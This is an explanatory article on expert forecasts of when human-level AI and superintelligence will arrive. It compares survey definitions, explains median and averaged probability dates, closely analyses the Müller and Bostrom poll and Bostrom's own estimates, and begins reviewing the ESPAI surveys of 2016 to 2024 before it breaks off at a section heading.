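# When will human-level AI and superintelligence arrive? How expert forecasts have changed since Bostrom's 2014 figures

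## What is being forecast, and how to read a forecast date

AI timelines are forecasts of when machines will be able to do the work that people now do. Such forecasts are about as old as the field. The founders of AI research conjectured in 1955 that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and promises of human-level AI within a few decades soon followed. In 1973 the British researcher Donald Michie reported a poll of 67 computer scientists on how long human-level AI would take. Since then various groups have asked similar questions of conference audiences, published AI researchers, the general public and people with a record of accurate forecasting.

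The most quoted answer is a 50% chance by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. It is usually attributed to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, but the figures are medians from a poll he ran with Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the poll in full. Later surveys have produced dates from the 2020s to the 22nd century.

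Some of that spread comes from people answering different questions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the apparent disagreement to differing definitions. They add that even when the definition is the same, people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

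### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most familiar term and the hardest to put a date on, because it has no agreed definition. A forecast date for AGI is uninformative unless the reader knows what the forecaster would count as AGI. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, written for *Scientific American* in September 2026, Musser said that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. That same month Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. Neither man named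 a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

Superintelligence is a higher bar. Bostrom defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". This requires both breadth and a high level of ability, and a system can have one without the other. A pocket calculator, Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reports that Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said current models are "in many ways superintelligent" at mathematics but can still fall short on common sense. Such models do not meet Bostrom's definition.

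High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the surveys' term for human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom coined it for their questionnaire because "human-level intelligence" tended to put respondents off, and because terms already in use, such as AGI or "the singularity", would have associated the poll with particular camps. Later surveys kept the term but changed its definition, so HLMI dates from two surveys may refer to quite different machines.

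Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which machines could take over every occupation. The term comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The ESPAI definitions have held steady. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of that year's questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so readers can compare one round with another.

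### The definitions side by side

Most of the survey dates in circulation are based on one of four sets of definitions. One is Müller and Bostrom's. Another is the ESPAI pair, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give in full in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe wrote a third for a survey of the American public and reported the results in *High-level machine intelligence*. The newest comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, and appears in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

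| Survey | Term | Range of work | Standard | Cost and availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | HLMI | "most human professions" | "at least as well as a typical human" | No condition |
| ESPAI (Grace and colleagues) | HLMI | "every task" | Better than human workers, with no human help | Cheaper than human workers; feasible, whether or not anyone uses it |
| ESPAI (Grace and colleagues) | FAOL | Every occupation | Better than human workers, with no human help | Cheaper than human workers; feasible, whether or not anyone uses it |
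| Zhang and Dafoe | HLMI | "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" | Better than today's median human at each task | No condition |
| LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | AGI | "every primarily non-physical occupation", on "at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks" | "outperform the 90th percentile professional human employee", at 2025 performance | Commercially available; running cost "no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor" |

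The ESPAI definition of HLMI is the hardest to meet. It isn't met if people remain better or cheaper at even one task, such as wiring a new house. The survey exempts work where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service. Zhang and Dafoe called the ESPAI definition stricter than their own and read it as machines beating all humans at all tasks. On that reading, a machine that met it would also meet their definition and Müller and Bostrom's, and would meet LEAP's once it was on sale.

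Respondents forecast FAOL more than sixty years later than HLMI, although the two should be about equally hard, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why the forecasts differ.

Müller and Bostrom set a lower bar, though how much lower is unclear. They concede that they should have specified whether "most" meant most of the professions that exist or the professions that most working people do. A machine could do most kinds of job and still be unable to do common ones such as driving, nursing or stacking shelves. One expert also objected that he or she could not say what a "typical human" was.

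Zhang and Dafoe's wording covers almost all tasks, which makes it look much more demanding. Taken literally, though, it sets a low standard for specialist work, because the comparison is with the median human, who can't perform surgery competently, rather than with the median surgeon or electrician. Members of the public may or may not have taken it literally.

LEAP's definition is hard to place on the scale because it sets a high standard of performance, that of a professional who outperforms nine in ten colleagues, but excludes physical work. A system with no robot body could meet it while failing ESPAI's test on plumbing alone, and could cost five times as much as the people it outperforms. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post gives a shorter definition, which requires the system to beat *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, but the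 published forecasts use the two-part definition in the table.

Definitions also differ in whether they refer to technical capability, deployment, or the transformation of society, three stages that Sarma and colleagues separate. ESPAI asks only about capability and instructs respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption". For individual tasks, it defines feasible as meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build the system in under a year if it chose to. Sarma and colleagues themselves miss this distinction when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the question tells respondents to ignore. (Language models did the primary drafting of their review, and people checked it.) Grace and colleagues raise the possibility that some survey respondents made the same mistake.

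### What a 50% date means

A forecaster's 50% date is the year by which they think the event has an even chance of having happened. Their 10% and 90% dates are the years by which they put that chance at one in ten and nine in ten.

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2090. She gives the year 2050 itself a probability of only about 2%, though a headline would report that she "predicts human-level AI in 2050". She spreads 40 percentage points of probability over the fifteen years between 2035 and 2050, or about 2.7 points a year, and another 40 over the next forty years, or one point a year. Arrival in 2038 or 2080 would therefore not show that her forecast was wrong. She even gives a one-in-five chance to arrival outside the range from 2035 to 2090.

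The range is therefore as informative as the 50% date. Someone who answers 2045, 2050 and 2055 gives the same 50% date as she does but has a very different view of the future.

Surveys get these dates in two ways. Müller and Bostrom gave respondents a set of probabilities and asked for the year that matched each one. Zhang and Dafoe asked how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 50 years, so an analyst has to estimate the 50% date from a curve fitted to the answers. ESPAI uses the first method with half of its respondents and the second with the other half.

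### Five answers, two averages

To report a group's view, someone has to boil many dates down to one. Suppose five people give these 50% dates:

2035, 2040, 2050, 2060, 2500

The median is the middle answer, 2050. The mean is the sum divided by five, or 2137, which isn't close to any of the five answers. If the last answer were 5000 instead of 2500, the mean would rise to 2637, but the median would still be 2050.

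Real surveys show this pattern because respondents can't pick a date before today but can pick one far in the future. Müller and Bostrom let them choose any year up to 5000 for the arrival of HLMI. Across all respondents, the median 50% date was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks, and it is the figure that became famous.

Answers of "never" are harder to handle. Müller and Bostrom offered "never" as an option, then left those answers out of the averages. If the fifth person in the invented group said "never" instead of 2500, leaving out that answer would lower the median from 2050 to 2045. The group would look more optimistic because one member had become more pessimistic. Counting "never" as later than every date would keep the median at 2050. In the real poll, the omission distorts the 50% date only slightly, since only 4.1% of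 respondents chose "never", but 16.5% chose it for the 90% date.

ESPAI uses neither of these averages. Grace and colleagues take the three pairs of year and probability from each person and fit a smooth curve to them, a gamma distribution, which gives that person's probability F_i(t) that the event has happened by any year t. They then average the curves over all n respondents:

F(t) = (1/n) × [F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_n(t)]

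The group's 50% date is the year at which F(t) reaches one half. A very late answer can delay this date, but only by a limited amount. If one person in five puts almost no probability on this century, the average reaches 50% once the other four average 62.5%, whether the fifth person's answer was 2500 or 5000. Sarma and colleagues call ESPAI's 2047 a median, which is right in the sense that it is the midpoint of the averaged curve, but it is not the middle respondent's answer.

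### Dates and horizons

A forecast horizon is the number of years between the day of the forecast and its 50% date. The horizon can shrink even when opinion about the date has hardly changed. In ESPAI, the 50% date for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but the horizon shrank from about 45 years to about 38, mostly because six years had passed.

Sceptics complain about the reverse pattern. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions of AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" whenever one asks. If the event is always forecast to be 25 years away, the predicted date moves one year later every year.

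A sensible forecaster who learns nothing new should move her date later, though by less than a year per year. The person in the earlier example gave 10% by 2035, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2090. If 2035 ends with no such machine, she must rule out the first 10% and rescale the remaining 90%. Her new 50% date is the year by which she had originally given 55% (the lost 10 plus half of 90), which is about 2055 if she had spread the later years evenly. Her horizon has shrunk from 24 years in 2026 to about 20 at the end of 2035. A forecaster whose date stays the same for a decade has therefore, in effect, become slightly more optimistic, and one whose date moves earlier has changed her mind by more than the shift in the date suggests.

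### "Without major negative disruption"

Most well-known HLMI dates are conditional. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and ESPAI uses the same words. In a 2011 survey, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked people to assume that no global catastrophe halts progress. These conditions are meant to separate guesses about technology from guesses about politics and disaster.

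The resulting date is conditional on science continuing undisturbed, so respondents who think disruption is possible would probably give a later date for the real world. Suppose a respondent sees a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 under that condition, but also a 10% chance of a war that would delay it until well after 2050. The overall probability by 2050 is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, and the unconditional 50% date is somewhat later.

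A great war or a collapse that closes the laboratories clearly falls outside the forecast. It is less clear whether regulation or a deliberate pause does. A law that slows the training of large models disrupts AI research, but it hardly stops "human scientific activity", and a respondent who favours a pause may not regard it as "negative". The instruction does not settle this, so some respondents will have allowed for such measures and others will have set them aside, and the published dates do not show who did which.

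ESPAI attaches the condition only to the HLMI question, not to the FAOL question, and Grace and colleagues list expected disruption among the possible reasons for the gap between the two dates. People who quote the HLMI date tend to omit the condition. The summary by Sarma and colleagues, for example, gives the 2047 figure without it, although the abstract of the journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues 2025, same title as the preprint) includes it ("If science continues undisrupted").

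LEAP's dates are conditional in another way. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year, supposing that this happens. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. Together, these imply a chance of roughly 40% (80% × 50%) that the panel will agree by 2050, rather than 50%, though medians from separate questions do not strictly combine. An unconditional 50% date would be some years after 2050, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. The forecast is also for the panel's agreement, which could come some time after AGI itself.

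## Bostrom's 2014 figures and the poll they came from

### The polls before 2012

Müller and Bostrom list four earlier polls, and they worded their own questions so that readers could compare the answers with earlier ones. In the oldest poll, from 1972, Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to reach "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". He published the answers as a graph, from which Müller and Bostrom took five values: 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These add up to only 62, so they are probably head counts rather than percentages. Either way, the median answer was 50 years, or about 2022, and two in five respondents expected it to take longer.

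In 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference to mark fifty years since the summer workshop there that launched the field. The audience included many prominent researchers, every living participant in the 1956 workshop, graduate students funded by DARPA (the US military's research agency) and a few theoreticians. They voted by wireless handset on multiple-choice questions. One question was how soon, at the earliest, machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 50 (41%) chose "more than 50 years", another 50 chose "never", and the other 23 expected it by 2056. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller, who had been there, later obtained them.

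The wording probably added to the "never" votes. The same audience also voted on when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, and only 14% chose "never". Some attendees seem to have thought that such a simulation was possible but would never cover *every* aspect of intelligence.

Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel polled a very different audience at AGI 2009, a conference for people who want to build general intelligence directly. They got 21 replies, on paper and not anonymous. The median dates respondents gave for a 50% chance of each milestone were 2030 for a machine passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing the Turing test (in which it has to pass for a human in conversation), and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

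Bostrom ran the last of the four polls with Sandberg (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011, *Machine Intelligence Survey*). They handed out forms at a January 2011 conference held by their own Future of Humanity Institute, and 35 people, about 41% of those present, filled one in. The definition was stricter than the one Bostrom used a year later, because the machine had to be able to "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median dates were 2028 for a 10% chance of such a machine, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. The middle half of the answers for the 50% date ran from 2040 to 2080. Two respondents implied that such a machine was impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom called the exercise "merely an informal polling of an already self-selected group".

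The dates in these polls depend heavily on who was asked. People at conferences about general AI put the 50% date between 2040 and 2050, except for the school exam, while four in five voters at Dartmouth said after 2056 or never. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Katja Grace's 2014 notes for an online group reading Bostrom's book, lists two more polls. Bruce Klein's had a median between 2030 and 2050, and Sandberg and Bostrom describe its respondents as mostly AI optimists. A 2005 poll by Bainbridge had a median of 2085. Grace guesses that many participants in the Klein, Bainbridge and Dartmouth polls were not AI experts, so greater expertise doesn't obviously explain either the early dates or the late ones.

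### Four groups and a short form

Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to several communities at once. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they contacted about 549 people in four groups:

- PT-AI: the 88 participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller had organised in Thessaloniki in 2011. Most were theorists who did no technical work, and they often took a critical view of claims that AI would progress easily.
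- AGI: the 111 people at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence in December 2012. Müller and Bostrom had organised one of these and hosted the other. Most participants did technical work and believed that the field should return to general intelligence as its goal.
- EETN: the roughly 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers.
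- TOP100: the 100 living authors with the most citations in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search. Most of them did technical work, they were older than the average academic, and the United States was strongly represented.

Each person got an email with a personal link and up to two reminders, except for the Greek members, whom Müller and Bostrom could reach only through a mailing list. The people who belonged to more than one group filled in the form once, but Müller and Bostrom counted their reply in each group, so the 170 replies probably came from slightly fewer than 170 people. Computer scientists sent 107 of the replies, philosophers 20, and psychologists and cognitive scientists 14.

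The form had only four questions on AI, because a short form was more likely to get answers. It first defined HLMI, then asked respondents to pick from a list the research approaches that might contribute most to it. Müller and Bostrom put this question first so that people would think about what HLMI involves before they named a year. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 47.9%, compared with 39.6% for artificial neural networks, and almost a third chose methods "currently completely unknown". Respondents' choices had no relevant correlation with the dates they later gave.

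About 30 respondents (17.8%) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" on that list, yet only seven answered "never" when asked in the next question for a 50% date. Unless the others left that question blank, they said that no method would help to build such a machine, then gave a year by which it was as likely as not to exist. Some people evidently read the options differently than intended, or filled in the form in a hurry.

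The famous dates came from the second question. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability "for such HLMI to exist", assuming that science continued undisturbed.

### The answers

| Group | Replies | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
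| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All, median | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| All, mean | | 2036 | 2081 | 2183 |
| All, "never" | | 2 (1.2%) | 7 (4.1%) | 28 (16.5%) |

The four groups hardly differ on the 10% date, which they all put between 2020 and 2024. They differ most on the 90% date, where 28 years separate the AGI conferences from the Greek association. The most-cited researchers and the Greek researchers both gave 2050 as the 50% date, but the most-cited researchers put the 90% date only 20 years later, in 2070.

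Leaving out the "never" answers matters most for the 90% date. If everyone else gave a year, there were 142 such answers, with a median of 2075. Counting the 28 "never" answers as later than any year would move the median about 60% of the way through those 142 years, sorted from earliest to latest. Working out how much later than 2075 that is would require the individual answers. Müller and Bostrom promised the raw data on a companion site, but the results page at PT-AI now has only a reference to their published chapter.

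### Where the 2040 comes from

Only the AGI group had a 50% date of 2040. The other three groups, which supplied 98 of the 170 replies, had dates of 2048, 2050 and 2050. The median of those 98 replies alone must fall between 2048 and 2050, because the median of a merged group can't lie outside the range of its parts' medians. Including the respondents from the AGI conferences therefore made the headline date eight to ten years earlier.

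They could do so because their participants were much more likely to reply. The AGI group made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who replied, while the Greek association made up 46% of those invited and 15% of those who replied. If Müller and Bostrom had given each group equal weight by averaging the four medians, they would have got 2047.

Rounding probably explains how the AGI group, with 42% of the replies, could pull the combined median to 2040 when fewer than half of the people in each other group gave a date that early. Sandberg and Bostrom noticed in 2011 that respondents typically rounded their answers to the decade. If many people in the AGI group wrote exactly 2040, then well over half of that group answered 2040 or earlier. Together with the early answers from the other groups, these would make up half of the total.

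The TOP100 row is a better guide than the combined one to what AI researchers thought in 2013. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) reviewed the existing surveys and found three recurring faults: the respondents mostly weren't AI scientists, they were mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI, or they hadn't been chosen by an objective criterion. He thought only the TOP100 poll avoided all three. Its 50% date was 2050, but that is the median of only 29 answers, and a handful of different respondents could have shifted it by years.

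Some secondary sources give the wrong dates for the TOP100 group. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists its medians as 2022, 2040 and 2075, which are the figures for all groups combined, and Grace's reading-group notes contain the same row. The paper gives 2024, 2050 and 2070, as does the 2016 paperback of Bostrom's book. The error hides a ten-year difference between the most-cited researchers and the AGI conference participants.

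### How "2040–2050" became "mid-century"

In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom give the 50% date as "around 2040-2050" rather than 2040. They don't explain the range, but it matches the spread of the four group medians, from 2040 for AGI to 2050 for EETN and TOP100. It is far too narrow to be a margin of error. Individual answers to the 50% question had a standard deviation of 153 years, mostly because of a few very late dates.

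Sandberg and Bostrom had already used "mid-century" in 2011, before the poll, to sum up a 50% date of 2050. They wrote that human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a "macroscopic probability" of occurring around then. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) used the phrase again after presenting the newer figures, concluding that HLMI has "a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century". If he took the table at face value, it would support a much stronger claim, an even chance by 2040 rather than a "fairly sizeable" one by roughly 2050. He adds that HLMI has a non-trivial chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later.

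Popular accounts tended to do the opposite. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction to the subject, reports a survey of "leading AI scientists" who on average expected human-level AI "as early as 2040". The leading scientists in the poll said 2050, while 2040 was the median for all respondents, including philosophers and AGI enthusiasts.

The 10% date caused a different confusion. In *Will superintelligent machines destroy humanity?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the first poster quoted a press report that about 10% of AI researchers expected a machine with human-level intelligence within ten years. A reader objected that the poll had instead found that half of the researchers gave a 10% probability by 2022. Another defended the report using a graph in the paper, which shows what proportion of the experts had reached each level of probability by a given year. Both statements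 can be true, because a tenth of the respondents may have put their 50% date within ten years while half put their 10% date in that period. But only the statement about half of the researchers gives the view of a typical respondent.

### What Bostrom made of the table

Bostrom reported the medians in the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, in a short passage on expert opinion at the end of a history of AI. He told readers to take them "with some grains of salt", because the samples were small and might not represent experts in general. He also gave the condition about undisturbed science in full.

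He also wrote that the figures were in line with other surveys. They are consistent with Klein's poll and the polls at general-AI conferences, but hard to reconcile with the AI@50 poll at Dartmouth, which he and Müller list in their paper. In that poll, 82% of the votes went to "more than 50 years" or "never". Its question set a more demanding standard, so the two results may not directly contradict each other.

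Bostrom quotes Nils Nilsson's forecast as a typical individual view. Nilsson, who had a long career in AI planning and robotics and wrote a history of the field, gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Judging from published interviews with about two dozen researchers, Bostrom thought this distribution fairly representative of experts in the area. But he stressed that opinions varied widely. Some practitioners confidently expected HLMI between 2020 and 2040, while others were just as confident that it would never come or was indefinitely far off.

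Bostrom writes that his own poll's medians "do not have enough probability mass on later arrival dates". Even assuming that science continues undisturbed, a 10% chance that HLMI will still not exist by 2075, or even by 2100, seems too low to him. People often call 90% by 2075 Bostrom's estimate, although he rejected that figure in the book that made it famous.

Bostrom gives no calculation for this in the passage, but the next paragraph suggests his reasons. AI researchers have a poor record of predicting their own field. Sceptics have repeatedly been wrong about what machines would "never" do, but practitioners more often underestimated how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world and overrated their own favourite technique.

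A participant in the online discussion of *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* asked whether Bostrom should trust his own opinion over the combined judgement of a large group of experts. The question is fair, but the evidence in the polls favors his view on this point. The 2075 date for a 90% chance excludes the 28 respondents who said that chance would never come. The 90% date was 2150 in the 2011 poll, which used a stricter definition and surveyed a different group, and Nilsson's was 2100. Müller and Bostrom also did not present the medians as forecasts for others to defer to. They write that their aim was to "gauge the perception" among experts, not to get well-founded predictions.

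### Bostrom's own dates

Bostrom had written about timing long before the poll. In Bostrom (1998), *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he outlined a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century, that is, by about 2033. The argument starts from the computing power of the brain. With 10¹¹ neurons, 5,000 synapses for each neuron, about 100 signals a second along each synapse and 5 bits in each signal, the brain performs

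10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

operations a second, which he rounds to 10¹⁷. That is his upper estimate. For a lower one he uses a calculation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the retina with computer programs that do the same job of detecting edges in an image. Scaled up to the whole brain, this gives 10¹⁴.

The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Computing power was then doubling every 12 to 18 months, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip grows exponentially. Supercomputers would reach the lower estimate after about six doublings, between 2004 and 2008. They would reach the upper estimate after about seventeen, in 2015 at the faster rate or 2024 at the slower one. AI researchers might wait up to another ten years for access to such machines.

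Human-level AI would also need the right software, and Bostrom's argument about software is much looser than his argument about hardware. He proposed copying the brain's learning rules and basic structure. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would understand these well enough in about fifteen years, or by 2012. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, because the machines would help build their successors and hardware would keep getting faster.

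Bostrom updated the paper with postscripts. In October 2005 he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, passing Moravec's estimate within the period Bostrom had forecast, but that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. In March 2008 he explained that he had chosen the words "the case for" deliberately, and that one could also make a case against. He gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033.

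This figure and the one in *Superintelligence* are both upper limits. Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%, and the chance of HLMI by 2100 below 90%. Neither figure gives his 50% date. According to The New Yorker's 2015 profile, *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, he "rarely makes concrete predictions", and his later interviews are consistent with this. On Gigaom's podcast *Voices in AI* in 2017, he said that human-level AI probably would not come for a while and that the time scales were very uncertain.

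Bostrom's more recent remarks show that he takes an early arrival more seriously than he did in 2017. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports that he told the *London Standard* "It's all happening now", and said that the speed of recent progress had impressed him and that the world seemed to be on track towards AGI. In an interview for Watson's *«L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années»*, he said that systems close to human level already exist. He gave no year in either remark, so they don't show how much probability he would put on any date.

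Bostrom's 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is about when superintelligence should arrive rather than when it will. Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026) describes models that weigh the risk of human extinction against the lives that people alive today would lose to ageing and disease during a delay. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* reports that some of the models favour moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before full deployment.

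### Objections to the poll, and the authors' replies

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do*, received the questionnaire because he was a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, but he refused to fill it in. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Müller and Bostrom quote his reply because it illustrates their main worry about the sample. If people who think HLMI is unlikely or a confused idea don't respond, the medians describe only the views of those who take it seriously.

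Müller and Bostrom had tried to get replies from sceptics too, asking people in the invitation to respond "even (or especially)" if they considered the exercise futile. They then drew a random sample of people who had not replied, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and urged them by personal email to respond. One from PT-AI and two from TOP100 did. Müller and Bostrom report only how far these late answers lay from each group's averages, but the answers are easy to work out from those differences. The two TOP100 researchers gave dates of about 2015, 2025 and 2030 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI, which made them far more optimistic than their colleagues. The late answer from PT-AI had a 10% date of about 2031 and a 90% date in the 2240s. Its 50% date works out at 2083 from the published mean but 2103 from the published median, so one of the entries for it is probably a misprint.

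Müller and Bostrom say the sample is too small for a confident judgement, but that they found no support for the idea that non-respondents expected HLMI later. The check is even weaker than this suggests, because 25 of the 28 people they pressed still did not answer, and anyone who shared Dreyfus's opinion would most likely be among those 25. Müller and Bostrom had also written in their letter to the TOP100 that the results would reflect researchers' views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion", and 29% of that group responded.

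A lesser problem is that many respondents knew the organisers. People in the PT-AI and AGI groups had attended events that Müller or Bostrom ran, and they sent 115 of the 170 replies, about two-thirds. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge this and see its effect in the response rates, which were 49% and 65% in those groups and 29% and 10% in the other two. There is little sign that it changed the dates. The PT-AI group gave a 50% date of 2048, and the two groups made up mostly of strangers gave 2050.

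The early date from the AGI group more likely reflects who goes to such conferences, since people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to work on it. Grace found a similar pattern in a collection of public predictions, where AGI researchers' predictions looked like the more optimistic half of AI researchers' predictions in general. She judged from such differences that selection for optimism could shift a group's median by a few decades at most. The poll can't show whether the AGI group's early date is a bias, and Grace pointed out that people who work closest to the problem may simply understand it better.

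Müller and Bostrom conceded that "most human professions" was vague, but they wanted a definition based on what a machine can do rather than on what intelligence is. Muehlhauser wrote a stricter version that shows how much theirs left unspecified. It requires a machine to match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after no more than six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the cost of that worker. A respondent who had 60% of occupations in mind, or who assumed that the machine must be affordable, would have been predicting the date of a different event. Readers can't tell from the answers what each respondent assumed.

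AI researchers may also be the wrong people to ask. A commenter on Grace's notes compared them to bakers, whose skill with cakes does not make them good at predicting the future of the cake industry. Others replied that AI researchers have information that outsiders lack, and that nobody has shown much skill at this kind of forecasting. The respondents were fairly modest about their own expertise. On a scale from 0 to 9, where 9 meant "expert", they rated it on average at 5.85 for the questions in the poll and 6.26 for technical AI.

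Muehlhauser regarded the TOP100 poll as the best evidence of its kind, but still concluded that people knew very little about when HLMI would arrive. His own 70% range was roughly 10 to 120 years from 2015. He wanted someone to repeat the poll every three to five years with the 300 most-cited researchers and a higher response rate. Müller and Bostrom had also hoped the poll would be repeated with exactly the same questionnaire, so that changes in the dates would reflect changes in opinion, but the much larger surveys that followed did not use the same one.

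## Surveys of published AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

Nobody has repeated Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, but AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers almost the same questions in each of its four Expert Surveys on Progress in AI (ESPAI). ESPAI defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) strictly, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Over the four surveys, the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2042.

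| Round | Authors from | Invited | Response rate | Analysed | 50% date for HLMI | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 1,634 | 21% | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| June–August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,270 | 17% | 738 | 2060 (first reported as 2059) | 38 years |
| October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | about 18,500 (estimated from the response rate) | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |
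| December 2024 | Same six | 19,874 | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years |

### Who gets an invitation

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI venues to take its surveys. The first two rounds drew from NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The 2023 round added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR.

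This method avoids the three faults that Muehlhauser found in most earlier polls. But ESPAI's respondents are generally less senior than Müller and Bostrom's TOP100 group, which consisted of the most-cited living authors. Anyone with one recent paper at an eligible conference can take part in ESPAI, including a doctoral student. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

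AI Impacts gives each person only some of the questions to keep the survey short. Of the 2,778 respondents in 2023, 1,714 answered the question about HLMI.

### 2016 and 2022: almost no movement

In the 2016 round, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the paper reporting the results was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017.

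Two 50% dates have been published for the 2022 round. Grace (2022) gave 2059 in a preliminary report, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, posted the day after the survey closed. Before the next round came out, AI Impacts changed its code slightly and cleaned the data better, which moved the date to 2060, as Grace and colleagues explain in a footnote. Both dates are based on answers from the same 738 people. The revised date is the better one to compare with 2047, but 2059 still appears in press reports.

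Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the date depends on how analysts fit and combine the curves, so it could move even if no one changed an answer.

Grace also wrote in 2022 that the timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016, but she was comparing the number of years from each survey to its forecast date. The date itself had moved earlier by two years, or by one after the correction.

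So the researchers' 50% date hardly changed in six years, a period that included OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) even moved later, from 2136 to 2164. Grace and colleagues also found that forecasts for 15 of 18 narrower tasks were later in the newer rounds than in 2016.

### The 13-year drop

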